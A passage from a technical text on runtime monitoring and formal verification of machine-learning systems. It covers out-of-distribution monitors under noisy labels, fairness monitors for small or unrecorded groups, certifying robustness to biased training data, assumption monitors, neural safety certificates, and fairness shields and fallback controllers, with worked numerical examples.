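The monitor can even flag a correct decision. If the network approves some of these applicants despite their labels, their records count as misclassified and are left out of the boxes. The monitor may then raise an alarm when the network later approves similar people.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, tested 20 detection methods on classifiers trained with unreliable labels, such as those collected from the web. The methods were poor at distinguishing unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier got wrong, so an alarm from such a monitor is weak evidence that the input is new. The results do not show how often a mislabelled group passes without an alarm.

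*Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2025) reports that training methods designed to cope with wrong labels improve classification but are largely ineffective when applied directly to detecting unfamiliar inputs. These methods correct the predicted probabilities for familiar classes, but detection depends on internal features that separate familiar inputs from everything else. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) cites a study in which detection became much worse as the researchers strengthened the misleading correlation between irrelevant features and the labels.

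### Setting the threshold

Developers usually set a monitor's sensitivity with validation data. Henzinger and colleagues enlarge the boxes until the false-alarm rate is acceptable. In one test with five familiar digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% eliminated false alarms. Cheng and colleagues instead increase the number of neurons that may differ until an alarm is likely to coincide with a misclassification. They expect the validation data to have the same distribution as the inputs in operation.

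Validation data drawn from the same records as the training data can hide the problem with small groups. In the lender's case, the alarm rates of 0.5% for the larger group and 92% for the smaller one average out to 0.7%, because the smaller group makes up only 0.2% of the records. A developer who accepts false alarms for up to 1% of applicants would approve this monitor. If the smaller group later makes up 10% of applicants, the overall rate will rise to about 10%, and nearly all of the false alarms will be for applicants in that group.

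Wrong labels distort the second method of calibration. If an alarm catches a prejudiced refusal that is labelled correct in the validation data, the alarm counts as false. The developer then makes the monitor less sensitive to eliminate that alarm.

Calculating the false-alarm rate separately for each group reveals the first problem but not the second. It also requires enough records that were not used to build the boxes. If the lender sets aside 20 of the 40 records and none of them raises an alarm, the 95% upper bound on that group's false-alarm rate is still 14%.

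## Under-represented groups, missing outcomes and biased labels

A monitor that tracks selection rates takes longer to detect unfair treatment of a small group, because few of the decisions involve that group. The lender's smaller group made up 0.2% of the records. If it makes up the same share of new applicants, the monitor may need about 100,000 decisions to detect that the group is treated unfairly. The monitor can never detect violations that depend on whether refused applicants would have repaid, because the lender never finds that out.

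### How a small group delays an alarm

The hiring function from earlier selects 35% of minority applicants and 50% of the others, and the ratio of the first rate to the second should be above 0.9. Suppose the developer plans a single check after N decisions and accepts a 5% error probability for each rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a rate estimated from n decisions has a margin of error of √(ln 40/(2n)), or 1.358/√n.

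If the observed rates equal the true ones, the highest ratio compatible with the data is (0.35 + ε₁)/(0.50 − ε₂), where ε₁ is the margin for minority applicants and ε₂ the margin for the others. The check reveals the violation if this ratio is at most 0.9, which means

ε₁ + 0.9·ε₂ ≤ 0.45 − 0.35 = 0.10.

If minority applicants make up a share s of the total, the two estimates use s·N and (1 − s)·N decisions. Putting these numbers into the margins and solving for N gives

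√N ≥ 13.58 × (1/√s + 0.9/√(1 − s)).

For small s the first term dominates, so N is roughly proportional to 1/s. The last column of the table uses the newer uniform margin for a monitor that checks after every decision.

| Minority share of applicants | Decisions for one planned check | Minority applicants among them | Decisions with constant checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,330 | 666 | 6,650 |
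| 5% | 5,370 | 268 | 26,400 |
| 1% | 21,900 | 219 | 107,000 |
| 0.2% | 99,800 | 200 | 480,000 |

An employer with 1,000 applicants a month could detect the violation after about six weeks if half of them belong to the minority. If only 1% do, a single planned check would take almost two years, and a monitor that checks continuously would take about nine years. When the group is small, fewer people suffer before the alarm, but the unfair treatment lasts much longer. Even if the developer knew the majority's rate exactly, the planned check would need 185 minority applicants.

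These figures are optimistic, because observed rates fluctuate around the true ones. A single check after 21,900 decisions would miss the violation about half the time. For a 95% chance of detecting it at a share of 1%, the developer needs about 51,500 decisions.

Merging small groups speeds up the check but can hide the violation. Suppose the group with the 35% rate makes up 1% of applicants, and the developer combines it with another group that makes up 9% and has a 50% rate. The combined rate is 48.5%, or 0.97 times the majority's, so the rule appears to hold, and more data on the combined group will strengthen that conclusion.

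### Outcomes that a refusal hides

A rule about selection rates needs only the decisions. Equal opportunity, another common form of group fairness, also needs the outcomes, because it compares acceptance rates among people who would repay. Cano and colleagues note that machine learning researchers usually assume the outcome becomes known whatever the decision. A real lender, however, sees repayments only from people who receive a loan.

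Suppose 200 people from each of two groups apply, and 100 in each group are qualified, meaning that they would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and accepted | 80 | 40 |
| Qualified and refused | 20 | 60 |
| Unqualified and accepted | 20 | 60 |
| Unqualified and refused | 80 | 40 |

The function accepts 80% of qualified applicants in group A and 40% in group B, a gap of 40 percentage points. But the lender can identify an applicant as qualified only if that person received a loan and repaid it. There are 80 such people in group A and 40 in group B, all of whom the function accepted. The measured acceptance rate is therefore 100% in both groups, and the measured gap is zero. Data on more applicants would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct this error.

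The selection rates don't reveal the problem either, since the function accepts 100 of the 200 applicants in each group. The only clue is that 80% of accepted applicants repay in group A, compared with 40% in group B, which suggests that the function is worse at picking out qualified people in group B. But the lender would see the same figures if all 100 refused applicants in group B were unqualified, in which case the function would have accepted every qualified person in that group.

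Without further assumptions, the lender knows only that between 0 and 100 of the refused applicants in each group are qualified. The acceptance rate for qualified people could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 100% in group A and from 29% to 100% in group B. The gap could be as large as 71 percentage points in favour of A or 56 in favour of B.

The lender can restore the estimate by approving some applicants at random. Suppose it gives loans to a random 10% of the people whom the function would refuse. That is 10 people in each group, and on average 2 of them repay in group A and 6 in group B. Each represents ten refused applicants, so the monitor estimates that the function refused 20 qualified people in group A and 60 in group B, and it recovers the true rates of 80% and 40%. This works only if the choice is random. It also costs money, because 12 of the 20 extra loans default on average,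 and a reliable estimate would require many more than 20 loans.

A cheaper option is to find out whether refused applicants repaid a loan from another lender. The developer then has to assume that those who did would have repaid this lender too, although the other loan may have had a different size or interest rate. Some refused applicants will not have found another loan.

### Groups that nobody recorded

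A monitor can't count decisions by group if the lender doesn't record group membership. Guessing membership, for example from names and addresses, can cause the monitor to miss a violation.

Suppose 5% of applicants are from a minority, the function selects 35% of them and 50% of the others, and the guess is right for 80% of each group. Out of 1,000 applicants, the monitor then counts 230 as minority applicants, but only 40 of them are. The function selects 47.4% of these 230 people and 49.8% of the remaining 770. The measured ratio is 0.95, which satisfies the rule, while the true ratio is 0.70.

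The developer can correct for wrong guesses if their frequency is known, perhaps from applicants who volunteer the information. Each measured rate is a mixture of the two true rates in known proportions, so there are two equations with two unknowns. In this example, the solution is

true minority rate = 6.13 × (rate for guessed minority) − 5.13 × (rate for the rest).

The correction multiplies the margin of error of the first measured rate by about six, so the monitor needs nearly 40 times as many decisions to restore the original margin. The correction also assumes that, within each true group, the function treats people the same whether their group was guessed correctly or not. If the function favours minority applicants with typical majority names, the corrected rate will be too low, because the monitor wrongly counts many of these applicants as in the majority.

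### Hidden states and changing populations

Other information may also be hidden. A regulator's monitor might see each applicant's group and the bank's decision, but not the credit score. Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik (2023), in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations*, model such a system as a Markov chain with partly hidden states. The enormous amounts of data mentioned earlier for hidden states come from their method, and its formula shows why it needs so much. For a simple rate, the margin after t observations is

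ε = √(9τ·ln(2/δ)/(2t)),

where τ is the developer's upper bound on the mixing time. This is Hoeffding's margin with 9τ times as much data. For their lending simulation, which has 171 states, they used a pessimistic bound of about 170,590 steps. With this bound, the monitor needs about 1.5 million times as many observations as it would if they were independent.

The time a monitor must wait to reach a given margin is proportional to the bound on the mixing time. In a second test, which used a random walk between the eight corners of a cube, one bound was 205 steps and a tighter one was 7.45, so the looser bound makes the monitor wait about 27 times as long. Developers should therefore try to tighten the bound before deploying such a monitor.

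A monitor can't give a useful bound for a part of the system it never observes. Henzinger and colleagues give the example of somebody who picks one of two biased coins at random and then tosses only that coin. The monitor gets no data about the other coin, however long it runs. Similarly, if a bank chose one of two lending policies at launch, its decisions reveal only the policy it uses. The method rules out such cases by assuming that the system keeps returning to every state. It also assumes that the system has settled into its long-run behaviour, which is plausible once the system has been running for a long time.

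When a population changes, old observations no longer describe it. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor for changing credit scores corrects these observations using the known effect of each event. It removes the changes from past observations to estimate the initial average, then adds them back to get the current average.

Suppose a group has 10 members, and the first three applicants have scores of 3, 2 and 4. The first two receive loans and repay them, and each repayment raises the group's average by 0.1. The monitor subtracts from each score any earlier changes in the group's average, which gives 3, 1.9 and 3.8, with an average of 2.9. Adding the total change of 0.2 gives a current average of 3.1. The plain average of the three scores, 3.0, would be slightly out of date.

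This monitor works without the bank's policy or a prediction of who will repay. It needs repayment records only for granted loans, because it assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. Missing outcomes do no harm as long as that assumption is true. If refused applicants turn to more expensive lenders and then default, their scores fall and the monitor doesn't detect the drop.

In simulations, the monitor took 3 microseconds per update, and its intervals contained the true gap in average scores. It also showed, as earlier research had found, that a policy designed to give equal opportunity led to a less fair distribution of credit scores in the long run than a policy that only maximised the bank's reward. This is probably because the equal-opportunity policy gave more loans to people in the disadvantaged group who then defaulted, which lowered their scores. A monitor of acceptance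 rates among qualified applicants would not have flagged this policy.

### Would better data have changed the decision?

Monitors examine the decisions of a finished function. A different kind of static proof examines the training procedure and asks whether an applicant would have received the same decision if the training data had been less biased. The specification for one applicant x is

for all D′ in B(D): the function trained on D′ gives x the same decision as the function trained on D.

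Here D is the actual training data, and B(D) is the bias set, which contains every dataset that the developer thinks might have existed without the bias. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees*, build bias sets from three basic kinds of error:

- Up to m records are missing.
- Up to l labels are wrong.
- Up to k records are fake or superfluous.

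The developer can combine these and restrict each to a group. For example, a bias set might allow that up to 1% of the women were wrongly given negative evaluations. If the data includes 1,000 women, the set contains more than 10²³ datasets. If records with numerical features may be missing, the set is infinite, so nobody could train a function on every dataset in it.

Their tool, Antidote-P, instead runs the training algorithm on ranges of values, much as interval bound propagation runs a network on ranges of inputs:

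1. For every question that the tree could use to split the records, it bounds how well that question separates the labels, over all datasets in the set.
2. It keeps every question that might be the best one for some dataset.
3. For each of these, it finds the branch that x falls into and bounds the share of each label there.
4. If the same label always wins, it certifies the decision, meaning that it has proved the specification for x. Otherwise the result is "unknown".

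Wrong labels affect small branches the most. Suppose a branch contains the lender's 40 records from the smaller group, and 24 of them have the label "repaid". The tree approves new applicants in this branch because 60% is a majority. If up to 5 labels may be wrong, the true share could be from 47.5% to 72.5%, so the approval is uncertain. In a branch with 20,000 records and the same share, 5 wrong labels change the share by at most 0.025 percentage points.

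Missing records affect the result less than wrong labels do. With 5 missing records, the share in the small branch would stay between 24/45 (53%) and 29/45 (64%), so the approval would not change.

Meyer and colleagues tested the tool on small decision trees that make at most two checks on each person's data. The table shows the share of test decisions that the tool certified when a given percentage of the training labels may be wrong. COMPAS here refers to the court records, on which the researchers trained their own trees.

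| Training data | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption (1,262 people) | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 7.1% |
| Adult Income (32,561 people) | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% | out of memory |
| COMPAS (4,629 people) | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% | 3.0% |

For COMPAS, 0.1% is only about five labels. Larger trees are harder to certify because the tool must allow for all the errors falling into any one branch. With 0.1% of labels wrong, the certified share on Drug Consumption fell from 94.5% for trees with one question to 8.5% for trees with three.

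The computation required also rises steeply with the amount of bias. On Adult Income, certifying one decision took 0.6 seconds when 0.1% of labels could be wrong, 810 seconds at 0.4%, and 5,200 seconds and 60 gigabytes of memory at 0.6%. On the other two datasets, it usually took less than a tenth of a second, mainly because they have far fewer distinct values to split on.

A decision that the tool can't certify may still be robust. The researchers also trained trees on 10,000 randomly altered versions of the COMPAS data, with 1% of labels changed, and found changed decisions in 15 of 100 test cases. The tool certified only 3% of decisions at that level, so more than 80% were neither proved robust nor shown to be fragile.

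Certification rates can differ greatly between groups. When up to 0.4% of COMPAS labels could be wrong, the tool certified the decisions for 50.4% of white women and 38.8% of white men, but for no Black defendants. The random search also found more changed decisions for Black defendants, so the difference is probably not just an artefact of the tool. But the gap depends on whose labels the developer thinks are wrong. When the bias set allowed errors only for white people recorded as not reoffending, the gap nearly vanished, and Black men had the highest rate.

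### An exact answer for linear models

For linear regression, Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, found a method that never returns "unknown". It covers wrong labels but not missing or fake records. The prediction for a person x is a weighted sum of the training labels,

ŷ = z₁·y₁ + … + zₙ·yₙ,

and the weights z depend only on the features of x and of the training records. If up to k labels may be wrong, each by a limited amount, the method calculates how much each label could raise the prediction and adds up the k largest effects. It does the same for lowering the prediction. This gives the exact range of predictions over the whole bias set.

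The simplest linear model predicts a person's salary as the average for their group, so each label has a weight of 1 divided by the size of the group. If ten salaries should each have been $10,000 higher, correcting them raises the prediction by $2,500 in a group of 40 but by only $5 in a group of 20,000.

When a decision isn't robust, the method returns a set of label changes that would alter it. The developer can check just those labels by hand instead of all of them.

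The researchers turned the model into a classifier by comparing its prediction with a cut-off. With up to 1% of labels wrong, 72.8% of decisions were robust on COMPAS and 50.7% on a Wisconsin income dataset. With up to 0.25% wrong, 18.6% of the income decisions were still not robust. Because the method is exact, each of these decisions would change for some choice of wrong labels.

Checking 10,000 people took 442.5 seconds. A faster version first bounds every weight of the model over the whole bias set and then reuses these bounds for each person. It took 22 seconds but left some robust decisions unproved, especially on handwritten digits.

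A small group is again at a disadvantage in the Wisconsin data, where only 2.6% of the records belong to Black people. Decisions about them were robust much less often than decisions about white people. The difference was small in Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, where the records are more balanced. When the researchers assumed that only Black people's labels could be wrong, robustness in Georgia improved for both groups. In Wisconsin it improved greatly for white people but hardly at all for Black people. The researchers suspect that better representation makes decisions more robust, but they have not proved it.

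Neither method applies to neural networks. The exact method also requires the standard closed-form solution for linear regression, so it doesn't cover models trained iteratively or with added fairness constraints.

### Choosing the bias set

All these proofs depend on the bias set, which the data alone can't determine. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem*, extend the idea to any kind of inaccuracy, such as scales that may be wrong by 5 grams or a survey that may have missed up to 20 members of a minority. They recommend choosing the set together with subject experts, and warn that the choice always involves a value judgement.

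For example, a pay gap between men and women could mean that women earn up to $10,000 too little or that men earn up to $10,000 too much. If the model predicts the average for each group, the first assumption makes only women's predicted salaries uncertain, and the second makes only men's uncertain. A developer who is unsure which assumption is right should run the proof for both.

The number of wrong labels is easier to estimate when the errors are accidental. In one of the 2023 paper's examples, someone inspects a small part of an e-mail collection and estimates that up to 2% of the e-mails have the wrong spam label. This may fail for prejudiced labels, because an inspector who shares the prejudice will approve them.

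Real bias can also be much larger than these methods can handle. In the earlier loan example, the lender knows the outcomes of only 200 of the 400 applicants. If the next function learns from those 200 outcomes, the missing records amount to 100% of the training data. On COMPAS, Antidote-P certified only 9.2% of decisions when the missing records could amount to 1% of the training data.

### Stable decisions can be wrong

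A certified decision is one that the suspected bias could not have changed, but it may still be wrong. Meyer and colleagues warn that their tool can certify a model that always gives somebody the wrong label.

This can easily happen if the bias set is too small. Suppose 1,000 earlier applicants fall into the same branch of a decision tree as a new one. The lender's managers accepted 300 of them and refused 700, and 300 of the refusals were due to prejudice. Without prejudice, they would have accepted 600, so the tree would accept the new applicant. If the developer allows for only 100 wrong labels, the share of acceptances can't rise above 40%, so the tool certifies the refusal. The bias set would have to allow for at least 200 wrong labels to reveal the problem.

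A high certification rate isn't evidence of a good function either. A training procedure that ignores the data and refuses everybody would be robust to any bias. Developers can also make a linear model more robust by increasing its regularisation, which pulls its weights towards zero, but Meyer and colleagues found that this reduces accuracy.

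## Dividing a property between proof and monitor

A prover that cannot establish a rule for every input may still establish it for most. The developer can then prove the rule under an assumption and let a monitor check at run time that the assumption holds. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* that both steps are needed because nobody can confirm an assumption about a function's environment until that environment is fixed, usually at deployment.

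### Proof under a monitored assumption

Let A be the assumption and Q the postcondition. The method has two parts:

1. Before deployment, a prover shows that for all x in X, if A(x) then Q(x, f(x)).
2. In operation, a monitor evaluates A(x) for each input and raises an alarm if it is false.

In the running example, the rule f ≤ 1.9 is false on the unit square but provable for x1 ≤ 0.9, because 2·x1 is then at most 1.8 and x1 + x2 is at most 1.9. The monitor only has to check whether x1 exceeds 0.9. If the inputs are uniform, it flags 10% of them. This catches every violation, since all violations have x1 above 0.9, but violations make up only 5.125% of inputs. The other 4.875% flagged obey the rule, so 48.75% of the alarms are false.

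A more precise assumption removes the false alarms. The rule holds exactly when x1 ≤ 0.95 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1.9, so the monitor needs one addition and a second comparison. Real networks rarely have such a simple exact condition. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) gives an upper bound on the probability that a system is safe even though its assumption has failed. The bound is the sum of two terms, one for the model of the system and one for the assumption. The paper also recommends splitting an assumption that is too complicated for one monitor into parts that separate monitors can check.

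The developer could just as easily check f ≤ 1.9 by computing f. Monitoring an assumption is more useful when the rule is hard to check at run time. Suppose again that outputs above 1 count as "high" and that x2 is the sensitive attribute. A prover can show that x2 never affects the decision if x1 > 0.5, because f is at least 2·x1 and therefore above 1. The monitor then only has to compare x1 with 0.5 instead of checking pairs of inputs.

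The method can also reduce the data a monitor needs. The modified hiring tree meets its required ratio of 0.9 as long as the gap in average college rank is at most nine places and the rest of the population model is correct. A monitor can therefore estimate the gap in rank instead of the selection rates. If the gap is five places, as in the original model, a single check at 95% confidence needs about 50 applicants from each group to confirm that the gap is below nine. Confirming the ratio directly would take about 500. But the smaller check is valid only if the rest of the model is correct, and it would miss a change in applicants' experience.

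When a proof depends on an assumption about the inputs, a monitor can check that assumption at run time and raise an alarm if it fails. The lender's fairness proof covered credit histories of 0 to 50 years, but the program enters −1 for applicants with no credit history. A monitor can send those applicants to a human instead of allowing an unverified decision. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes monitors of this kind for networks that a prover has found safe only in certain regions of the input space.

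The monitor needs checking too. Sokolsky and colleagues point out that input libraries may reformat the data before the program reads it, so they verify that an alarm corresponds to a violated assumption. If the lender's monitor compared a raw age of 68 with a limit written for ages scaled from 0 to 1, its alarms would be meaningless.

### An assumption about a network's outputs

The assumption can also concern the outputs of a network that is too complex to verify. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) studies an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A 24-layer network, TaxiNet, estimates from a camera image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. An ordinary controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within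 8 metres of the centre line and point within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

The researchers left the network out of the proof. They let its estimates take any value and computed which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft safe. In the simplest version, the taxiway has three zones. Turning right from the centre takes the aircraft into the right-hand zone, pointing outwards, and only a left turn can then keep it on the taxiway. The monitor therefore aborts if the next estimate would make the controller do anything but turn left. The monitor doesn't need to measure the aircraft's true position, because the starting position and the commands determine it.

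This monitor has 7 states. A version with 101 zones has 301 states and took 82 seconds to generate, so the method takes little computation even though the network is large. However, the proof relies on a simplified model in which the aircraft jumps from zone to zone.

Aborts are also common. The researchers estimated TaxiNet's error rates from 11,108 images. At the error rates in their published model, the network has a 26% chance of causing an abort immediately after such a right turn. As runs get longer, the probability of at least one abort approaches 1, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

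### A safety certificate for a satellite

Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) compared a static check with a monitor on the same task in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*. A chaser satellite approaches a target and must stay within a region from which it has a clear line of sight. Its state is described by six numbers, three for relative position and three for relative velocity.

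The proof of safety uses a certificate, a function B that assigns a number to every state. It must satisfy three conditions:

- B is at least 0 in every initial state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B ≥ 0, (rate of change of B) + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

The third condition prevents B from falling below 0, so the system can never reach an unsafe state. For example, suppose a robot at position x must not pass a wall at 1. With B = 1 − x and α(B) = B, the condition limits the robot's speed towards the wall to 1 − x, so it has to slow down as it approaches and never passes the wall.

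For the satellite, B is itself a ReLU network, so it may violate the conditions. A static prover, SEEV, checked four such networks over the whole state space. It proved the two small ones correct in 50 and 253 seconds. It produced no result for the third within two hours and proved the fourth incorrect in 6 seconds.

The monitor checks the certificate only where the satellite may go soon:

1. It observes the current state and computes a cone, a region containing every state that the satellite could reach within a chosen number of steps.
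2. If the cone contains no unsafe state, the monitor waits for the next observation.
3. Otherwise it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B = 0.
4. It checks the certificate around this point, one activation pattern at a time. For a fixed pattern, B is a linear function, so each check is quick. It then moves on to patterns that differ in one neuron.
5. If a condition fails inside the cone, it raises an alarm.

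Henzinger and colleagues ran the monitor on 323 paths from random starting states. The table shows how many led to an alarm, depending on how far ahead the monitor looked. Each step is 0.1 seconds.

| Certificate network | Static check | 40 steps | 80 steps | 120 steps | 160 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | proved, 50 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | proved, 253 s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
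| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no verdict after 2 hours | 5 | 26 | 63 | 113 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | refuted, 6 s | 5 | 31 | 68 | 124 | 181 |

The monitor found violations in the 8-layer certificate, on which the static prover had reached no verdict. The counts for this network are doubtful, because from 80 steps onwards the runs with and without an alarm total 306 to 318 instead of 323.

A longer lookahead raises more alarms because the cone grows. An alarm means the certificate is wrong somewhere in the cone, possibly in a place the satellite never visits. With a lookahead of 40 steps, even the refuted certificate was good enough on 318 of the 323 paths.

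In this test, the monitor took between 2.5 and 10.4 milliseconds per step on average. In plots for individual starting states, its average running time stayed below 16 milliseconds per step for lookaheads of up to 200 steps, well within the 100-millisecond control interval. From the starting state plotted for the two incorrect certificates, the monitor detected violations only when it looked more than about 70 steps ahead.

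A static proof is still the better choice where one is available. Monitoring the smallest network takes about 4 milliseconds per step, so after 21 minutes of flight it has used as much computing time as the 50-second proof, which the developer needs only once.

### One path instead of the whole space

Henzinger and colleagues explain the monitor's advantage with a calculation. Suppose the states form a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 1, and we know a limit L on how quickly the certificate and the system can vary. To check a condition to within a precision c, a prover can test points spaced c/L apart. That takes about (L/c)^d points for the cube, but only L/c for a path of length 1. With L/c = 100 and the satellite's six dimensions, the cube needs a trillion points and the path needs 100.

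The actual saving is smaller because nobody knows the path in advance, so the monitor has to check every state the satellite might reach. If that region spans a tenth of the cube in each of the six dimensions, it still contains about a million points.

To compute the cone, the monitor needs a correct model of the satellite's motion and correct limits on its thrust, but it doesn't need access to the controller. The experiments used a linearised model of the orbit. If a real thruster pushed harder than the stated limit, the satellite could leave the cone, and the absence of an alarm would guarantee nothing. A second monitor could check this assumption by testing whether each newly observed state lies in the cone computed one step earlier.

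The guarantee also depends on timing. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the fail-safe response takes h seconds, the monitor must look 2ε + h seconds ahead. One ε covers the check itself, and the other covers the wait for the next result. With ε = 0.1 and h = 5, the monitor must look 5.2 seconds, or 52 steps, ahead. Every check must finish within ε. Checks take 16 milliseconds on average, but one could occasionally take longer than 100 milliseconds. The researchers suggest running overlapping checks in parallel if one takes too long.

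### Taking over after an alarm

An alarm prevents a violation only if something acts on it. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller normally runs the system, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when a monitor detects danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends this design for robots and vehicles that use large AI models, because a prover can verify the backup controller even when the main model is far too large to verify.

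In the running example, where f sets a robot's speed, the backup could set the speed to 1 whenever x1 exceeds 0.9. The combined program then satisfies f ≤ 1.9 on the whole square, because the proof covers inputs with x1 up to 0.9 and the backup covers the rest.

A shield changes individual actions instead of handing control to a backup controller. For the same rule, it could replace f with the smaller of f and 1.9. This changes only the 5.125% of outputs that would have broken the rule, while the backup controller changes 10%. With either method, the robot obeys the speed limit for every input, but the new speed may still be wrong for the situation.

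### Shields that change decisions

A shield can also enforce a rule about selection rates. The shield in *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) receives each applicant's group, the classifier's recommendation and a penalty for changing it, then makes the final decision. It guarantees that after a fixed number of decisions, T, the groups' actual acceptance rates differ by at most a chosen limit.

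Suppose T is 100 and the limit is 10 percentage points. After 99 decisions, the company has accepted 25 of 50 applicants from group A and 19 of 49 from group B, and the last applicant belongs to group B. Refusing this applicant would leave B's acceptance rate at 38%, 12 points below A's. Accepting the applicant would raise it to 40%, which is within the limit, so the shield accepts whatever the classifier recommends.

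To choose the interventions with the lowest penalty, the developer computes the shield backwards from the last decision. A final result within the limit has zero penalty, and one outside it has an infinite penalty. At each earlier point, the calculation compares the expected future penalty of following the recommendation with that of changing it. This is feasible because only the counts matter, not the order of past decisions. For T = 100, the calculation took about a second.

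The calculation uses an estimate of who will apply and what the classifier will recommend. If this estimate is wrong, the shield may change more decisions than necessary, but its guarantee still holds, unlike that of a static fairness proof. Like any rule about past decisions, the guarantee needs no confidence intervals.

Cano and colleagues tested shields on four common datasets, including COMPAS and Adult Census. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the limit in 44% of cases for acceptance rates and 65% for equal opportunity. With a shield, they never exceeded it at the end of the period. For a limit of 10 percentage points, the loss of accuracy was below 9% in every test on acceptance rates but reached about 60% in some tests on equal opportunity.

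The equal-opportunity version also requires the true outcome after every decision, including refusals, so a lender could not use it without further assumptions.

Repeating the shield every T decisions does not guarantee fairness over the whole run. Suppose the first 50 applicants to a company are 1 person from group A and 49 from group B, and the company refuses them all. The next 50 are 49 from A and 1 from B, and it accepts them all. The two groups have equal acceptance rates within each period, but overall the company has accepted 98% of group A and 2% of group B.

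One remedy is to keep both groups' rates within the same fixed range in every period. For a range 10 percentage points wide, this requires at least 10 people from each group per period, because a group with fewer people may have no possible rate inside the range. The shield doesn't intervene in periods when either group has fewer than 10. The lender's smaller group makes up 0.2% of applicants, so a period would need about 5,000 applicants to include 10 people from that group on average. A shield with shorter periods would rarely protect this group.

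In simulations of ten periods with 50 decisions each, this version achieved fair acceptance rates in 83% of runs and equal opportunity in 56%. A version that recalculates the shield after each period, taking past decisions into account, succeeded in every run. It has its own condition on how many people from each group appear, but the runs that broke that condition were still fair.

### Interventions that come too late or do harm

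A robot moving at 2 metres per second that can brake at 1 metre per second squared needs 2 metres to stop. If the alarm comes 1.5 metres from a wall, even a perfect backup controller cannot prevent the collision. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that their fail-safe may not react in time if the satellite is already close to leaving the safe region.

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, measured how often this happens with a robot arm. Their certificate allows for random disturbances and uses the opposite sign. B is at least 1 outside the safe region and must not rise on average. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each step by

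1 + λ · (change in B),

where it chooses λ ≥ 0 before the step. If the certificate is valid, the score doesn't grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The monitor can therefore check after every step without accumulating false alarms within a run.

The choice of λ affects how soon an alarm comes. If λ is always 1/B, the score equals B divided by its starting value, so with α = 0.1 the alarm comes when B has increased tenfold. If B starts at 0.05, the alarm comes at 0.5, but if it starts at 0.2, the alarm comes only at 2, when the robot may already have left the safe region. Cao and colleagues therefore adapt λ to recent changes in B and set it to zero while B is falling so that the score does not drop.

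They tested the monitor on a robot that opens a drawer, puts a bowl on a plate and puts a bottle on a rack. In 180 runs, they introduced faults such as rotating the robot's commands or pushing its hand. In one setting, an alarm locked the arm. In another, they corrected the robot's control policy using data from earlier runs.

| Outcome of 180 faulty runs | No intervention | Stop at the alarm | Corrected policy |
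|---|---|---|---|
| Arm left the safe region | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Task completed | 12 | 10 | 101 |

Stopping prevented most of the unsafe movements, but in some runs the arm left the safe region within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had enough evidence. These results required a lower alarm threshold early in each run, which raises the permitted false-alarm probability from 10% to about 27%. With the ordinary threshold, 40 runs were unsafe instead of 19. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without a fault.

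The monitor raised an alarm and stopped the robot in 137 runs, at least 54 of which would have stayed in the safe region without intervention. Few of the faulty runs would have succeeded even without the stops, so the robot completed only two fewer tasks. Stopping can do more harm elsewhere, for example if an aircraft stops while crossing an active runway. A backup action therefore needs its own specification and proof.

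An alarm may also indicate a problem with the certificate rather than any danger. In one of the simulated systems that Cao and colleagues tested, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none left the safe region, so stopping those runs would not have improved safety.

Fairness interventions can also come too late. Suppose a company has accepted 350 of 1,000 minority applicants and must raise that rate to 45%. It would have to accept the next 182 minority applicants regardless of their qualifications, and the people it wrongly refused earlier would gain nothing. In their work on fairness at run time, Cano and colleagues suggest less abrupt interventions, such as changing a decision only with a small probability or using different credit-score thresholds for each group, but these take longer to correct a large gap.

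A shield may also treat similar people differently. In the earlier example, the last applicant from group B got the job because of the counts. An identical applicant a week earlier might have been refused, which would violate individual fairness.

### Returning counterexamples to training

Developers can also use a violation to improve the function. In a learner–verifier loop, a training program produces a controller and its certificate, and a prover checks them. If the prover finds a counterexample, the developer adds it to the training data and trains again. The loop ends when the proof succeeds or time runs out. A learner–monitor loop works the same way, except that the counterexamples come from the running system.

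Developers learn little from a monitor's counterexamples about groups and conditions that rarely occur. But these counterexamples are more realistic than a prover's, and they can come from an environment that the developer modeled incorrectly.

Each counterexample also needs a correct output before it can serve as training data. The point (1, 0) refutes f ≤ 1.9, but the rule doesn't determine whether the right speed there is 1.8 or 0.2. If the lender gets those outputs from managers who share the original prejudice, retraining will reinforce it. When a shield changes decisions, the developer should record the original recommendations too, or the classifier's errors won't appear in the records.

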